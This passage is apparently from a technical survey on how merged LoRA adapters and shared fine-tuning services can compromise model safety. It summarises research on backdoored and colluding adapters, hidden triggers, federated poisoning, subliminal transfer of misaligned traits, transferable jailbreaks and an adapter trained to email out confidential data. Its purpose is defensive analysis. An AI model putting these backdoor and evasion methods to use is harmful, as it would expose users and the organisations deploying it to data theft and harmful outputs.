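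Finally, some of the tests are easy, and a merge that refuses every plain request may still comply when someone rewords the request as a jailbreak. Ma and colleagues found that Qwen merges were much easier to jailbreak than Llama merges with similar results on plain requests. Most of that weakness seems to come from the base model, since Qwen's maths merges were no easier to break than Qwen itself under the one attack for which they report both. Song and Zheng recommend combining automated scores, standard benchmarks and adversarial tests, and checking whether a merged model's safety varies with its capability.

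### What to expect from merging two honest adapters

If a chat model reliably refuses harmful requests, merging in the average of two adapters for narrow tasks, such as mathematics and coding, should leave its refusal rate on direct harmful requests about the same, give or take a few percentage points. Jailbreaks that work on the chat model will probably still work on the merged model.

The outlook is less certain if the adapters were trained on broad instruction data. Qwen lost eight points with the Alpaca adapter alone. Two such adapters might reduce safety more than one when added at full strength, or about as much when averaged, but the studies here don't make that comparison on a hard set of requests. With a weakly aligned base model like Mistral, even a harmless maths adapter will probably reduce safety somewhat. If one of the two adapters is meant to provide safety, the LoRI results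 suggest that merging may remove a substantial part of its effect.

The user can check this by sending the same harmful requests to the chat model, to the chat model with each adapter separately, and to the merged model. Fifty requests may be too few, because a model that complies with none of them could still have a true compliance rate as high as about 6%. Complying with none of 400 would put the rate below about 1%. Detecting a rise from 20% to 28%, like the one with Alpaca, also takes several hundred requests.

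Harmless requests are also worth including in tests of merged models. The merges by Choudhary and colleagues would look good on a test that used only harmful requests, but they refused 19% to 27% of harmless ones, compared with 7% for the original model. A customer whose own adapter never caused such refusals could start seeing them because of the other party's adapter.

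## Experiments with adapters and models built to cause harm

Someone who secretly wants a merged model to misbehave can do much more damage than the contributors in those merges, who were careless at worst or had openly published an uncensored model. Researchers have shown that a single malicious contribution can keep its effect when a victim merges it with several benign ones. They have also built pairs of models or adapters that mostly refuse harmful requests when used separately but comply once merged.

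All these attacks depend on combining weights, so they don't threaten other tenants on a server that keeps adapters isolated.

### Backdoors in merged image classifiers

In the first attacks on merging, researchers planted backdoors in image classifiers, so that a trigger such as a small patterned patch made the classifier give the attacker's chosen label. Pawlak and colleagues note that such backdoors are hard to detect because the model performs as expected on inputs without the trigger.

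Merging weakens ordinary backdoors as a side effect. It multiplies each contributor's changes by a fraction, often about 0.3, and a backdoor designed for full strength may stop working. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) measured this on CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. Before merging, four existing backdoors worked on 89% to 100% of images containing their triggers. After the researchers merged the backdoored classifier with five clean ones, none worked on more than 30%.

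The BadMerging attack is designed to work whether the merge gives the attacker's changes a large or a small weight. With a patch covering 1% of the picture, it succeeded on 97% to 100% of triggered images under five merging methods. Under simple addition, the merged model's accuracy on clean images was 76.4%, compared with 76.5% without the attack, so a user who checked only accuracy would not have detected it.

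BadMerging could also corrupt a skill that another party had contributed. For example, an attacker who supplied a classifier for everyday objects could make the merged model label other traffic signs as stop signs, even though an honest party had supplied the traffic-sign classifier. The attacker needed only the name of the target label and five pictures of stop signs. The attack worked on 93% to 99% of traffic signs that carried the trigger, depending on the merging method. The honest party could not have found the problem by testing its own classifier, which had no backdoor.

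Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *LoBAM* that BadMerging's success rate on the attacker's own task fell from 99% with full fine-tuning to between 47% and 59% with LoRA, depending on the rank. They suggest that LoRA changes the weights too little for the backdoor to survive. Their attack, also called LoBAM, strengthens the part of the change that carries the backdoor while keeping the overall change about as large as an honest contributor's.

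With one attacker and five honest contributors who used full fine-tuning, the LoBAM attack succeeded on 95% to 100% of triggered images under three merging methods. Under AdaMerging, which learns how much weight to give each contributor, the rate was 71% to 90%. When the honest contributors used LoRA, as the attacker did, the attack succeeded at least 98% of the time under every method, perhaps because their smaller changes interfered less with the attacker's.

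These results show that a backdoor can survive merging, but not that an attacker can remove refusals the same way. For that attack to work, a language model has to keep complying over hundreds of tokens, each of which depends on the ones before, whereas an image classifier only picks one label from a list.

### Adding a backdoor to someone else's adapter

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, hid backdoors in coding and mathematics adapters for Llama 2 7B. One backdoor made the model mention Amazon when a user asked about OpenAI. This happened in 85% of answers with the coding adapter and 92.5% with the mathematics adapter, but in none with a clean coding adapter. The attacker needed to add only one or two backdoor examples for every 100 normal training examples, and the adapters still performed about as well at coding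 and mathematics as clean ones.

The backdoor and the useful skill were largely separate. Removing one type of layer from the mathematics adapter reduced the share of answers mentioning Amazon from 92.5% to 35% without lowering the mathematics score. An attacker might therefore be able to make the backdoor separately and attach it to useful adapters later.

In *LoRATK*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained a backdoor adapter once and merged it with several task adapters without further training. The merged adapters kept the backdoor and most of the task adapters' usefulness. An attacker could take popular adapters by honest developers, add the backdoor and upload the results as new adapters.

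In this attack, the attacker does the merging, and the victim only downloads a single file that works as advertised. The honest author's file stays clean, but their work makes the malicious copy attractive. Liu and colleagues argue that people are more willing to try adapters than whole models from unknown sources because adapters are so easy to try.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the attack with a backdoor adapter and a task adapter that modified different layers, and measured refusals. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters refused 98% to 99% of harmful requests before the attack and 9% to 10% afterwards, while its accuracy on the task changed by about one percentage point or less. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters refused at most 2% of harmful requests before the attack, so its refusal rate could hardly fall further.

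Combining harmful behaviour with useful skills isn't always this easy. *JailbreakLoRA* points out that the two goals tend to interfere with each other during training, particularly when the adapter has to be good at several tasks. Attackers still need the adapter to be useful, because that is why people download it.

### One malicious contributor to a merged language model

*RogueMerge* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of the original scenario, in which the victim merges one malicious language model with several benign ones. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B separately for following instructions, mathematics, multilingual questions and medical questions, then merged the four models. The attacker supplied the instruction-following model. When testing harmful requests, the researchers also merged in a fifth model, trained for safety, to make the attack harder.

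One attack was a backdoor in which a trigger word made the model output a particular web address. A separate attack, with no trigger, was meant to make the merged model comply with harmful requests in general, including both simple requests and harder jailbreaks. The table gives average success rates across four merging methods.

| Attacker's method | Trigger works on attacker's task | Trigger works on others' tasks | Complies with simple harmful requests | Complies with jailbreaks |
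|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | 0% | 2% | 27% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0% | 0% | 3% | 40% |
| Merge Hijacking | 0% | 0% | 4% | 41% |
| LoBAM | 23% | 52% | 19% | 54% |
| RogueMerge | 100% | 99% | 77% | 68% |

A trigger that an attacker added by simple fine-tuning worked almost every time before merging and never afterwards. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that language models generate each token from the earlier ones, so when a small disturbance from the merge changes one token, errors build up in the tokens that follow. They conclude that earlier attacks fail on language models, but this is too strong for LoBAM, whose trigger worked about half the time on other contributors' tasks.

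RogueMerge succeeds because the attacker prepares the model in advance for many possible merges. The attacker doesn't need to know which merging method the victim will use or whose models will be included. The merged model complied with 54% to 92% of simple harmful requests, depending on the merging method, even though the merge included a model trained specifically for safety.

The attack weakened as the researchers added models from more honest contributors to the merge, and the overall rate of harmful compliance fell from 88% to 64% with five tasks. It also weakened when the victim gave the malicious model less weight, but it still worked at weights from 0.25 to 0.4, the range the researchers consider usual. They argue that much smaller weights are rare because a contributed model would then add little useful skill.

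The attack also worked on models other than Llama. With Qwen2.5-7B, the compromised merge complied with every simple harmful request and 79% of the jailbreaks, compared with 1% and 16% for an uncompromised one. Compromised merges of the newer Qwen3 and Granite 3.3 8B complied with about 80% of all the harmful requests.

The victim would not have noticed the attack from ordinary benchmark results. The compromised merges did better than honest ones on the tasks that the contributors had trained for. When merging was done by simple addition, the honest merge scored 123% of the base model's performance on average, and the compromised merges scored 128% to 133%. The attacker had trained the malicious model to remain useful after merging, which honest contributors usually don't do. Someone who picks models by their benchmark results might therefore prefer the malicious one.

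Another version of the attack breached confidentiality by making the merged model reveal its hidden system prompt in 78% of attempts, compared with about 8% when no contribution was malicious.

### Parts that are unsafe only together

A victim might catch these malicious models by testing each one before merging. An attacker can try to avoid detection by splitting the harmful change between several parts, as in the earlier toy example where each adapter lowered the refusal score a little.

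*Colluding LoRA* (2026) combined two adapters, one that made a model write like Shakespeare and one for mathematics. Both were good at their advertised tasks. On AdvBench, models with either adapter alone complied with about as few harmful requests as the original model, often none. With both adapters, Llama 3 8B complied with up to 98.2% of them. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 100% according to one automatic judge and 91.1% according to another. The requests needed no trigger or special wording.

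The pair was less effective on HarmBench than on AdvBench. The researchers had trained the adapters on other AdvBench requests, so the AdvBench results partly measure how well the attack works on requests similar to its training data. The HarmBench results are probably a better guide to how well it works on unfamiliar requests, and there the model still complied with many more requests when both adapters were used than with either alone.

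When the researchers instead merged each of the two adapters with an unrelated coding adapter, the model kept refusing. This is good evidence that the particular pair caused the failure, rather than merging in general. An honest user who happens to pick only one of the two is therefore probably safe.

The main tests added both adapters at full strength. The researchers also measured how the model's losses varied with each adapter's strength, and concluded that small reductions in strength would probably not prevent the attack. Averaging the two adapters halves each one's change to the model, which is a much larger reduction.

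Splitting the attack across more than two adapters brought little benefit. A single harmful adapter was easy to spot because the model complied with harmful requests when only that adapter was loaded. With the attack split across two adapters, the compliance rate for each one alone fell to about that of the original model, and with three it fell slightly more. A fourth added almost nothing, and each extra adapter makes it less likely that a user will combine the full set. MergeBackdoor, a 2025 attack, also hides a backdoor across parts that look harmless alone, but according to *Colluding LoRA* it needs a trigger in the user's input.

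The TrojanMerge attack, described in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, splits the change between two full models and works with ordinary averaging. The researchers tested pairs from three model families and measured the share of AdvBench requests with which each model complied:

| Model | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| First parent, original | 3.1% | 1.0% | 25.0% |
| First parent, modified | 26.3% | 23.3% | 23.1% |
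| Second parent, original | 8.1% | 1.9% | 21.9% |
| Second parent, modified | 29.0% | 3.1% | 26.2% |
| Merge of originals | 1.9% | 3.1% | 24.0% |
| Merge of modified models | 71.9% | 81.0% | 85.4% |

The merged models were far less safe than either of their parents, so most of the loss of safety came from combining them. But the researchers' claim that the parents stay about as safe as the originals is only partly true. Three of the six modified parents became 21 to 23 percentage points more likely to comply. The first Llama 2 parent, for example, went from complying with about 16 of the 520 requests to about 137, a change that anyone comparing it with the original would notice. The claim holds for the second Llama 3 parent and roughly for the two Mistral parents, although the original Mistral models already complied with more than a fifth of the requests.

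The modified models also lost general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, the first Mistral parent's score fell from 64.1% to 48.1% and the second's to 49.7%. The Llama models lost 5 to 10 points. The paper calls these losses minimal, but a user comparing models by benchmark scores would probably reject the Mistral models. The adapters in Colluding LoRA are harder to notice this way because they left MMLU scores almost unchanged.

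TrojanMerge works best when the victim gives both parents similar weight. With nine tenths of the weight on one parent, the Mistral merge complied with 47% of requests instead of 85%. Lowering the overall strength of the merge also reduced compliance, to 20% for Llama 3 at a scaling factor of 0.4. A version of DARE that discarded 80% of each parent's changes reduced the Llama 3 rate to 14%. Where the paper doesn't specify merge settings, the researchers tried several and reported the most harmful result, so some headline figures are closer to a worst case than to what a typical user would get.

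Even so, the attack worked with four different merging methods. For each one, the rate of harmful compliance, averaged over the three families, was between 74% and 79%. A user who leaves the settings at values that preserve both parents' skills is unlikely to avoid the attack just by choosing a more elaborate method.

### Poisoned factors in joint training

When parties use federated learning to train one adapter together, each party, called a client, sends its A and B matrices to the server. Dong, Xu and colleagues describe an attack on this arrangement, Gradient Assembly Poisoning, in *Low Rank Comes with Low Security*. The server receives A and B separately and never checks their product, so a malicious client can send two matrices that each look normal but together produce a harmful update.

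Checking the adapter's matrices A and B separately can fail. Suppose B is the row (1, 1) and A is the column (1, −1). Their product is 1 − 1 = 0, so the adapter changes nothing. If a client sends the column (1, 1) as A instead, each matrix has the same size as before, but the product is 2. A server that checks only the sizes of A and B can't tell the two cases apart.

Real servers can also compare each client's matrices with those of other clients. *LoRA Unverified Product Poisoning* (2026), an entry in the AI security company Promptfoo's vulnerability database, explains that the attack can pass checks of both size and similarity. It adds that servers handle the matrices separately to save computation.

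Checking each client's own product would still not be enough if the server averages the A matrices and the B matrices separately, because multiplying the averages produces the cross terms described earlier. A malicious B could pass the check with its own A and still cause harm when multiplied by another client's A. The server needs to check the product of the averaged matrices, because that is the change it will apply to everyone's model.

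This attack applies only to parties that agree to train a shared adapter, which customers of a hosted service such as Tinker don't do.

### What an attacker would need in practice

All the success rates above apply only once the victim has merged the attacker's contribution. In a public collection, the attacker first has to persuade someone to choose it from thousands of others. This is especially hard for attacks that need two parts.

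Suppose a user merges two adapters, picking each independently and in proportion to its popularity. A malicious adapter that accounts for 1% of choices would be in about 2% of merges. If an attack needs two particular adapters, each with 1% of choices, both would be in only 0.02% of merges. The attacker can improve these odds by publishing the adapters as a set and recommending that people use them together, as *Colluding LoRA* suggests. LoRATK avoids the problem because its victims only have to download one adapter.

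Instead of choosing models from a public collection, several companies might agree to build one model by sharing versions they have trained on private data, a scenario Zhang and colleagues describe in *BadMerging*. A malicious company would not need to compete for downloads, because the others have already agreed to include its model. Those companies may also have no way to inspect its training data.

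An attacker who only wants answers to harmful requests gains little by removing the refusals from someone else's merged model, because they can already download an uncensored one. Another attacker might do it to embarrass a company or harm its users. A hidden trigger could be more useful if the company's model has access to private data or tools, because the attacker could use the trigger without changing how the model treats everyone else.

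A trigger also makes the attack much harder to find. Without one, a merged model that complies with 77% of simple harmful requests, as in the *RogueMerge* tests, has less than a one-in-a-million chance of refusing ten independent requests in a row. A short safety test before release would reveal the problem, even if the victim had never tested the separate parts.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of RogueMerge designed to comply with harmful requests only when they contained the made-up word "GoodMagic". Without the word, the compromised merge complied about two percentage points less often than an honest merge, so it would have looked slightly safer in an ordinary safety test. With the word, it complied with about 66% of harmful requests. Testing with more ordinary requests would not expose the attack, because a tester has no reason to include a word that only the attacker knows.

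## Experiments on indirect routes: generated data and shared weaknesses

Experiments have shown that one tenant can change another's model by supplying text for it to train on, even when their weights, caches and batches are completely separate. They have also shown that an input that defeats the refusals of one tenant's model can work on another tenant's model with the same base, although this shared weakness comes mostly from the base model and not from the other tenant.

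### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pass on a trait through unrelated text, an effect they called subliminal learning. They told GPT-4.1 to prefer owls, had this "teacher" write sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a "student", another copy of GPT-4.1, on those numbers. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite. Preferences were also passed on when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers.

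Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student models. Students trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* takes its title from one student's advice to a user who was tired of her husband.

### Why a shared base matters

Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason why the effect depends on a common starting point, and Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, develop it further. Suppose fine-tuning has changed the teacher's weights from θ₀ to θ₀ + δ. The student starts at θ₀ and learns to copy the teacher's outputs on unrelated prompts. If δ is small, those outputs differ from the student's by about Jδ, where J records how much each output changes with each weight. One training step to reduce the squared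 error, with learning rate η, changes the student's weights by

Δ = η JᵀJδ

The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

δ · Δ = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

To a first approximation, then, the step can't move the student in the opposite direction to the teacher's fine-tuning, whatever the prompts are about.

A toy model with two weights illustrates this. Suppose its output on number prompts is w₁ + w₂, and w₁ also controls its preference for owls. Fine-tuning has raised the teacher's w₁ by 1, so its number output is 1 higher than the student's. Training the student to match that output raises both of its weights by 0.5. The student therefore gains half of the teacher's added preference for owls from numbers alone. In a different base model, the number output might be w₂ − w₁, and copying the same numbers would then lower w₁.

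The guarantee is weak because the overlap can be close to zero and real fine-tuning takes many steps, although Li and colleagues find that part of the alignment survives this longer training. They tested the theory on networks that classify handwritten digits. A student learned to recognize digits by copying a teacher's unrelated outputs on random noise, but only if both networks had started from the same weights.

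In language models, the student seems to learn mainly one direction in the teacher's internal activity. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that telling the teacher to love an animal shifts its activity in one direction, and that training the student on numbers the teacher wrote shifts the student's activity the same way. Undoing the student's shift removed more than half of the trait. The directions are partly specific to each model. Pushing an OLMo model along its own direction for a trait made it worse at predicting numbers written by a Qwen model with that trait.

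### Transfer between different bases

The first tests between different base models found no transfer. Cloud and colleagues could not pass the owl preference from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen3.6 teacher to count letters and then had it answer unrelated questions. Training on those answers raised a Qwen3.6 student's counting accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%. A Nemotron student trained on a Qwen teacher's answers scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control, although it could reach 80.9% when trained directly on counting.

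Later work showed that the effect is weaker but can still occur when the student and teacher have different base models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of small student models on numbers generated by teachers with a favourite animal. The table shows how many students favoured the animal more than every control model did, and how much their probability of naming it typically rose.

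| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with the same initial weights, pretrained on data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia models with different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

The initial weights here are the random ones from before pretraining, so the first row corresponds to two tenants of the same base. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that had also damaged the student's general language ability.

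Tang and colleagues also trained students on text the students wrote themselves, with the teacher supplying its probabilities for each next token. They found no consistent advantage for same-model pairs with this method. A tenant can train this way after downloading another tenant's adapter, but not with only that tenant's text.

### How fragile the effect is

Researchers disagree about how easily subliminal learning occurs. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared under full fine-tuning. Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, traced this pattern to the training settings. With 250,000 examples and a suitable learning rate for each rank, adapters of every rank tested, from 2 to 256, acquired the trait. Low ranks needed only about 10,000 examples. Fully fine-tuned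 models also acquired the trait as the data grew towards a million examples. Since most public adapters have low ranks, tenants probably train in the range that needs the least data.

Nief and colleagues also found that the trait often appears only when the student's prompt resembles the one used in training. In one test, they trained a Qwen model to like wolves, using numbers and Qwen's default system prompt. The model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with that system prompt but in 12.9% without one, close to the original model's 8.9%. A tenant who tests a model without its usual system prompt could therefore miss a trait that customers will see.

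Changing the text does not reliably prevent transfer. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites work in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the signal, but other researchers have found transfer through paraphrases. When Tang and colleagues replaced a Pythia teacher's sequences with random numbers that appeared at the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained, compared with 5% to 36% for OLMo.

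*Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* calls the effect very brittle, since changing any one of many conditions can remove it. It also says that nobody can yet reliably predict which traits will transfer. The brittleness therefore gives tenants little reassurance, because they can't tell in advance whether a particular dataset is safe.

### Training on another tenant's text

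The experiment closest to the tenant case is in Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. The researchers did the following:

1. They fine-tuned a chat model on bad answers of one narrow kind, such as harmful medical advice. This became the teacher.
2. The teacher answered ordinary questions on 29 topics.
3. Another AI model removed any answers that still looked misaligned.
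4. A fresh copy of the original chat model trained on the remaining answers.

With Llama-3.1-8B, the original model gave answers that were both coherent and misaligned to 6.7% of questions about medicine and sport. The teachers did so 83.3% of the time and the students 57.6%.

Some of this may be ordinary imitation of slightly bad advice that passed the filter. Solutions to mathematics problems are less likely to contain such advice, but students trained on the teachers' solutions still gave misaligned answers 25.6% of the time. Each pass through the ordinary questions also used only 1,200 answers, whereas *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that most demonstrations use tens of thousands of examples.

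If the teacher belonged to one tenant and the student to another, this would be interference through generated data. The second tenant could get such data by downloading a public dataset or collecting replies from the first tenant's chatbot. Oskar Hollinsworth, a researcher at the nonprofit FAR.AI who reviewed Cloud and colleagues' paper for *Nature*, told Live Science that an attacker could do this deliberately by fine-tuning a model to have a hidden malicious goal, using it to write useful training data, and publishing the data for others who fine-tune the same base.

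Dubiński and colleagues showed that number sequences can carry a backdoor. Their teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Students that learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token in the sequences did so for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with male names or no names. A student trained only on the text needed 4.5 million sequences, and its rate of French answers peaked at 17.0% before ending at 8.5%. In another test, students trained on numbers from a teacher that cheated at computer chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Those students also learned from probabilities, so a tenant with only the text would probably see a weaker effect.

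None of these studies involved two independent customers, but the training step is the same whoever owns the models. A more important limitation is that a real tenant would usually mix the generated text with its own data, which could dilute the effect. Askin and colleagues also did not measure refusals of harmful requests, and they made their teachers misaligned on purpose. An honest tenant whose model has lost only a few refusals has much less to pass on. Good behaviour transfers too. When misaligned students trained with an aligned teacher, their misalignment fell almost to the original model's level.

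### One input that works on many models

Tenants who never exchange any text still share the base model's weaknesses. In August 2026, Zhe and colleagues reported that a piece of adversarial text added to a harmful request can get many merged models with the same base to comply, even though those models refuse nearly all harmful requests without it. The researchers knew the target models' base but had no access to the targets while preparing the text.

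They also tried the inputs on models fine-tuned on a single task and not merged. The table shows the share of attempts that produced a harmful reply, averaged over ten merges or five single-task models for each base.

| Base model | Merged models | Single-task models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 66% | 38% |
| Llama 2 13B | 61% | 32% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68% | 33% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 89% | 49% |
| Qwen 7B | 78% | 42% |
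| Gemma 7B | 75% | 35% |

The merging method made little difference. For Llama 2 7B, six methods gave average rates between 58% and 68%. Rates varied more with the pair of models merged, from 44% to 76%.

These figures somewhat overstate the danger. People read 50 of the replies counted as successful from merged Llama 2 7B models and judged that 34 gave specific harmful help and 16 were vague or incomplete. If that proportion holds generally, about 45% of attempts on those merges produced specific harmful help, rather than the 66% counted as successful. The base models are also old and small, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

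### A weakness inherited from the base

Zhe and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to the shared base in their main argument, but mainly to merging in an appendix. Their results better support the first explanation. The inputs worked much less well on models with a different base, and they worked in a third to a half of attempts against unmerged models. The unmerged models had trained on different tasks, so the obvious thing they had in common was the base.

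Merging may still add to the problem, since the rates were much higher for merged models. But the researchers designed the inputs for merged models, which could explain some or all of the difference. Testing the same inputs on the original chat models would help separate the two explanations.

*One Leak Away* (2025) provides further evidence that models can share weaknesses without being merged. It tested five models fine-tuned from Llama 2 7B on different tasks and found that adversarial inputs prepared on one worked on the others at moderate but consistent rates.

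An unmerged model would have the same weakness if its owner were the provider's only tenant, so no other tenant has damaged it.

The weakness still matters to a tenant who relies on the base model's refusals, because an attacker can prepare an attack without access to that tenant's model. The attacker can download the base model, or become a customer, and practise on their own fine-tuned copy. The victim's logs would contain no sign of the attack until the attacker sent the finished input. The attacker can then reuse the same work against every other tenant of that base, so many products could fail on the same day.

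A tenant can reduce the risk with further safety training. After Zhe and colleagues trained merged models to refuse requests containing such inputs, the success rate fell from 66% to 18% for Llama 2 7B, from 68% to 16% for Llama 3 8B and from 78% to 21% for Qwen. A provider could instead strengthen the shared base model, but each tenant would have to move to the new version and might need to retrain any adapter trained on the old weights.

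## Provider documents, marketplace surveys and incident reports

Customers of a hosted service can't inspect its caches, batches or training software, so they depend on the provider's promises and on what outsiders discover. Microsoft, Amazon and Google promise that only the customer can use its fine-tuned model, and they restrict who can read the customer's data. None of the commitments described below guarantees that other customers' activity won't change the model's behaviour. There appears to be no public case in which one customer's fine-tuning changed another's safety behaviour. However, security researchers have broken into shared platforms and gained enough access to read or alter other customers' work.

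### What the large cloud companies promise

In the privacy page for its Foundry service, last revised in October 2025, Microsoft promises that a customer's prompts, replies and training data are not available to other customers or to OpenAI, and that fine-tuned models are "available exclusively for your use". Microsoft also says that the models are stateless, meaning they store no prompts or replies, and that it doesn't use customers' text to retrain the base models. This rules out interference from base weights gradually absorbing what other customers send, but it doesn't cover batches, or keys and values that the software stores outside the model.

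The September 2024 version of Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* was more specific than the 2025 page. It described customers' interactions with a model as "logically isolated" and listed protections including encrypted connections and "exclusive access to allocated GPU memory". Exclusive memory could help keep one tenant's stored results away from another, but Microsoft didn't specify whether each customer had its own memory or only the service as a whole. The 2025 page omits this passage, and its change log doesn't explain why. Microsoft may have changed its hardware arrangements or just its wording.

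Microsoft also offers service-level agreements, which set performance targets. One covers availability for all customers. Another covers delays for customers with a certain type of reserved capacity, which gives them some protection if other traffic slows their models down. Neither agreement covers the content of the models' replies.

Two of Microsoft's other measures could limit the damage from interference. A filter separate from the model checks prompts and replies for harmful content, so it could catch some harmful replies whatever caused them. Microsoft also tests fine-tuned models for harmful replies before deployment and records whether each model may be deployed, but these tests can't detect interference that begins later.

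AWS, Amazon's cloud division, describes a stricter separation in training. According to its *Amazon Bedrock FAQs*, Bedrock makes a separate copy of the base model for each customer and trains that copy. AWS promises that only that customer can access the trained copy. If each customer's model also runs as a full separate copy, no other tenant's adapter runs on it. But Amazon's engineers also describe running many adapters on shared copies of open models, so customers need to find out which arrangement applies to their model.

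AWS's other protections mainly concern confidentiality. AWS's *Data protection* says that Bedrock runs models in accounts that their developers can't enter. This keeps the developers from reading customers' prompts, but it doesn't separate customers from each other. AWS's *Encryption of custom models* describes how customers can encrypt a fine-tuned model with their own key and withdraw Bedrock's access to it. This encryption doesn't prevent interference through a cache or batch, which can only occur while the model is running, because Bedrock has to decrypt the weights to run it.

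AWS also warns that a fine-tuned model can repeat parts of its training data and advises customers to remove confidential material before fine-tuning. Exclusive access to the weights therefore doesn't keep the data secret if the customer lets the public chat with the model.

Google has published the most detailed design. Google Cloud's *Adaptation of Large Foundation Models* (2023) describes how its Vertex AI service handled a request to a fine-tuned model:

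1. Vertex AI loaded the customer's adapter from storage reserved for that customer and cached it to save time.
2. It sent the adapter and the request to a shared copy of the base model.
3. The shared model used the adapter for that request and returned the reply, without changing its own weights or storing the request.

In this design, the base weights stay frozen and each request uses its own tenant's adapter, which satisfies two premises of the argument for side-by-side serving. If Google meant literally that the request isn't stored, later requests also couldn't reuse its keys and values. Google's description doesn't cover how the service forms batches.

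Google also trained each customer's adapter on virtual machines in a project reserved for that customer. Faults like those in SkyRL, where tenants took turns in one training program, would be much less likely there. But Google's description reflects its system on 11 July 2023, and Google warned that the details could change. Google Cloud's more recent *Data governance and generative AI* describes the company's base models as frozen, but that statement concerns a search product, not fine-tuning.

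### Services that train customers side by side

When Thinking Machines Lab launched Tinker, it said that users share machines to keep costs down. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker*, if a GPU fails, the service restores the training state on a working one and tries again. The software then has to match the restored weights and optimizer data to the right customer.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use*, dated January 2026, commits the company to keeping customers' confidential datasets secret and to not training its own models on their content. Customers own the changes they make to the company's models, but the company accepts no liability for the creation of fine-tuned models.

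The terms also let the company suspend a customer whose activity could harm "the systems or content of any of our other customers". The terms elsewhere count a model's outputs as customer content, so this clause could arguably cover activity that changes the replies of another customer's model. But it doesn't guarantee the affected customer anything. Large customers can negotiate agreements that override these terms, so some may have stronger promises.

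ModelScope is the only provider here that explicitly promises "No interference between training sessions". In its example for Twinkle, an open-source training system, four tenants share a base model. One trains on private examples, another continues pretraining, a third uses reinforcement learning and the fourth only runs the model. The three training tenants use adapters of different ranks. The software therefore has to keep many settings separate, but ModelScope's short announcement doesn't describe any test of whether it does.

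AgentScope's *TuFT*, another open-source system, lets several users train adapters on shared machines through the same interface as Tinker. AgentScope advertises this sharing but makes no promise about isolation. Anyone can install the software, so a customer would need a promise of isolation from whoever runs it.

| Service | Who may use the fine-tuned model | Who may read the data | Closest statement about interference |
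|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Foundry | Only the customer | Not other customers or OpenAI; Microsoft staff may review flagged text | Models are stateless |
| Amazon Bedrock | Only the customer | Not model developers | Trains a separate copy for each customer |
| Google Vertex AI (2023) | Only the customer | Google staff need a business reason, and Google logs their access | Shared model stays frozen |
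| Tinker | Customer owns its changes | Company keeps confidential datasets secret | Company may suspend customers who could harm others |
| Twinkle | No statement | No statement | "No interference between training sessions" |
| TuFT | No statement | No statement | None |

As expected, the three large cloud companies promise exclusive use and confidentiality but not unchanged behaviour. A provider may isolate its tenants well without promising unchanged behaviour, and such a promise would not rule out bugs. But without one, a customer has little basis for a complaint if its model's refusals change.

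### What public hubs check

When people download adapters and merge them themselves, no provider makes promises about the result. It is also hard to measure how often they do this, because merging usually happens on a user's own computer and leaves no public record unless the user uploads the result. Kliukovkin's census of Hugging Face counted adapters and their downloads, but download figures don't show which adapters people combine. Uploaders can label a model as a merge, so counting the labels gives only a minimum. MergeKit's developers wrote in 2024 that people had already merged thousands of models.

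Hugging Face scans uploaded files for malware, exposed passwords and keys, and dangerous code in pickle files, which can run programs when loaded. Most adapters now use the newer safetensors format, which stores only numbers and a short description of them. The scans protect the computer that loads the file, but they don't test how the model responds to requests.

In a September 2026 demonstration, the software company Red Hat reproduced an attack from the security research group originsec, using an adapter that secretly emailed confidential drug research to an outside address. Of the adapter's 270 training examples, 130 taught the theft and 140 taught ordinary behaviour, including sending legitimate emails. Training took six and a half minutes on a consumer graphics card.

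Red Hat tried four prompts on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. With the adapter, the model tried to email out the confidential drug research contained in two of the prompts, and it behaved normally on the other two. Without the adapter, it behaved normally on all four. The email tool was a stand-in that only wrote to a local file. The test shows that the attack can work, but four prompts are too few to measure how reliably it works.

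A malware scan would miss this adapter's harmful behaviour because it is in the weights. Searching for a trigger phrase wouldn't help, since the model reacts to a topic rather than fixed wording. Hugging Face scans safetensors files for other kinds of threats, so Red Hat, which sells security products for this problem, exaggerates when it says that nobody scans them.

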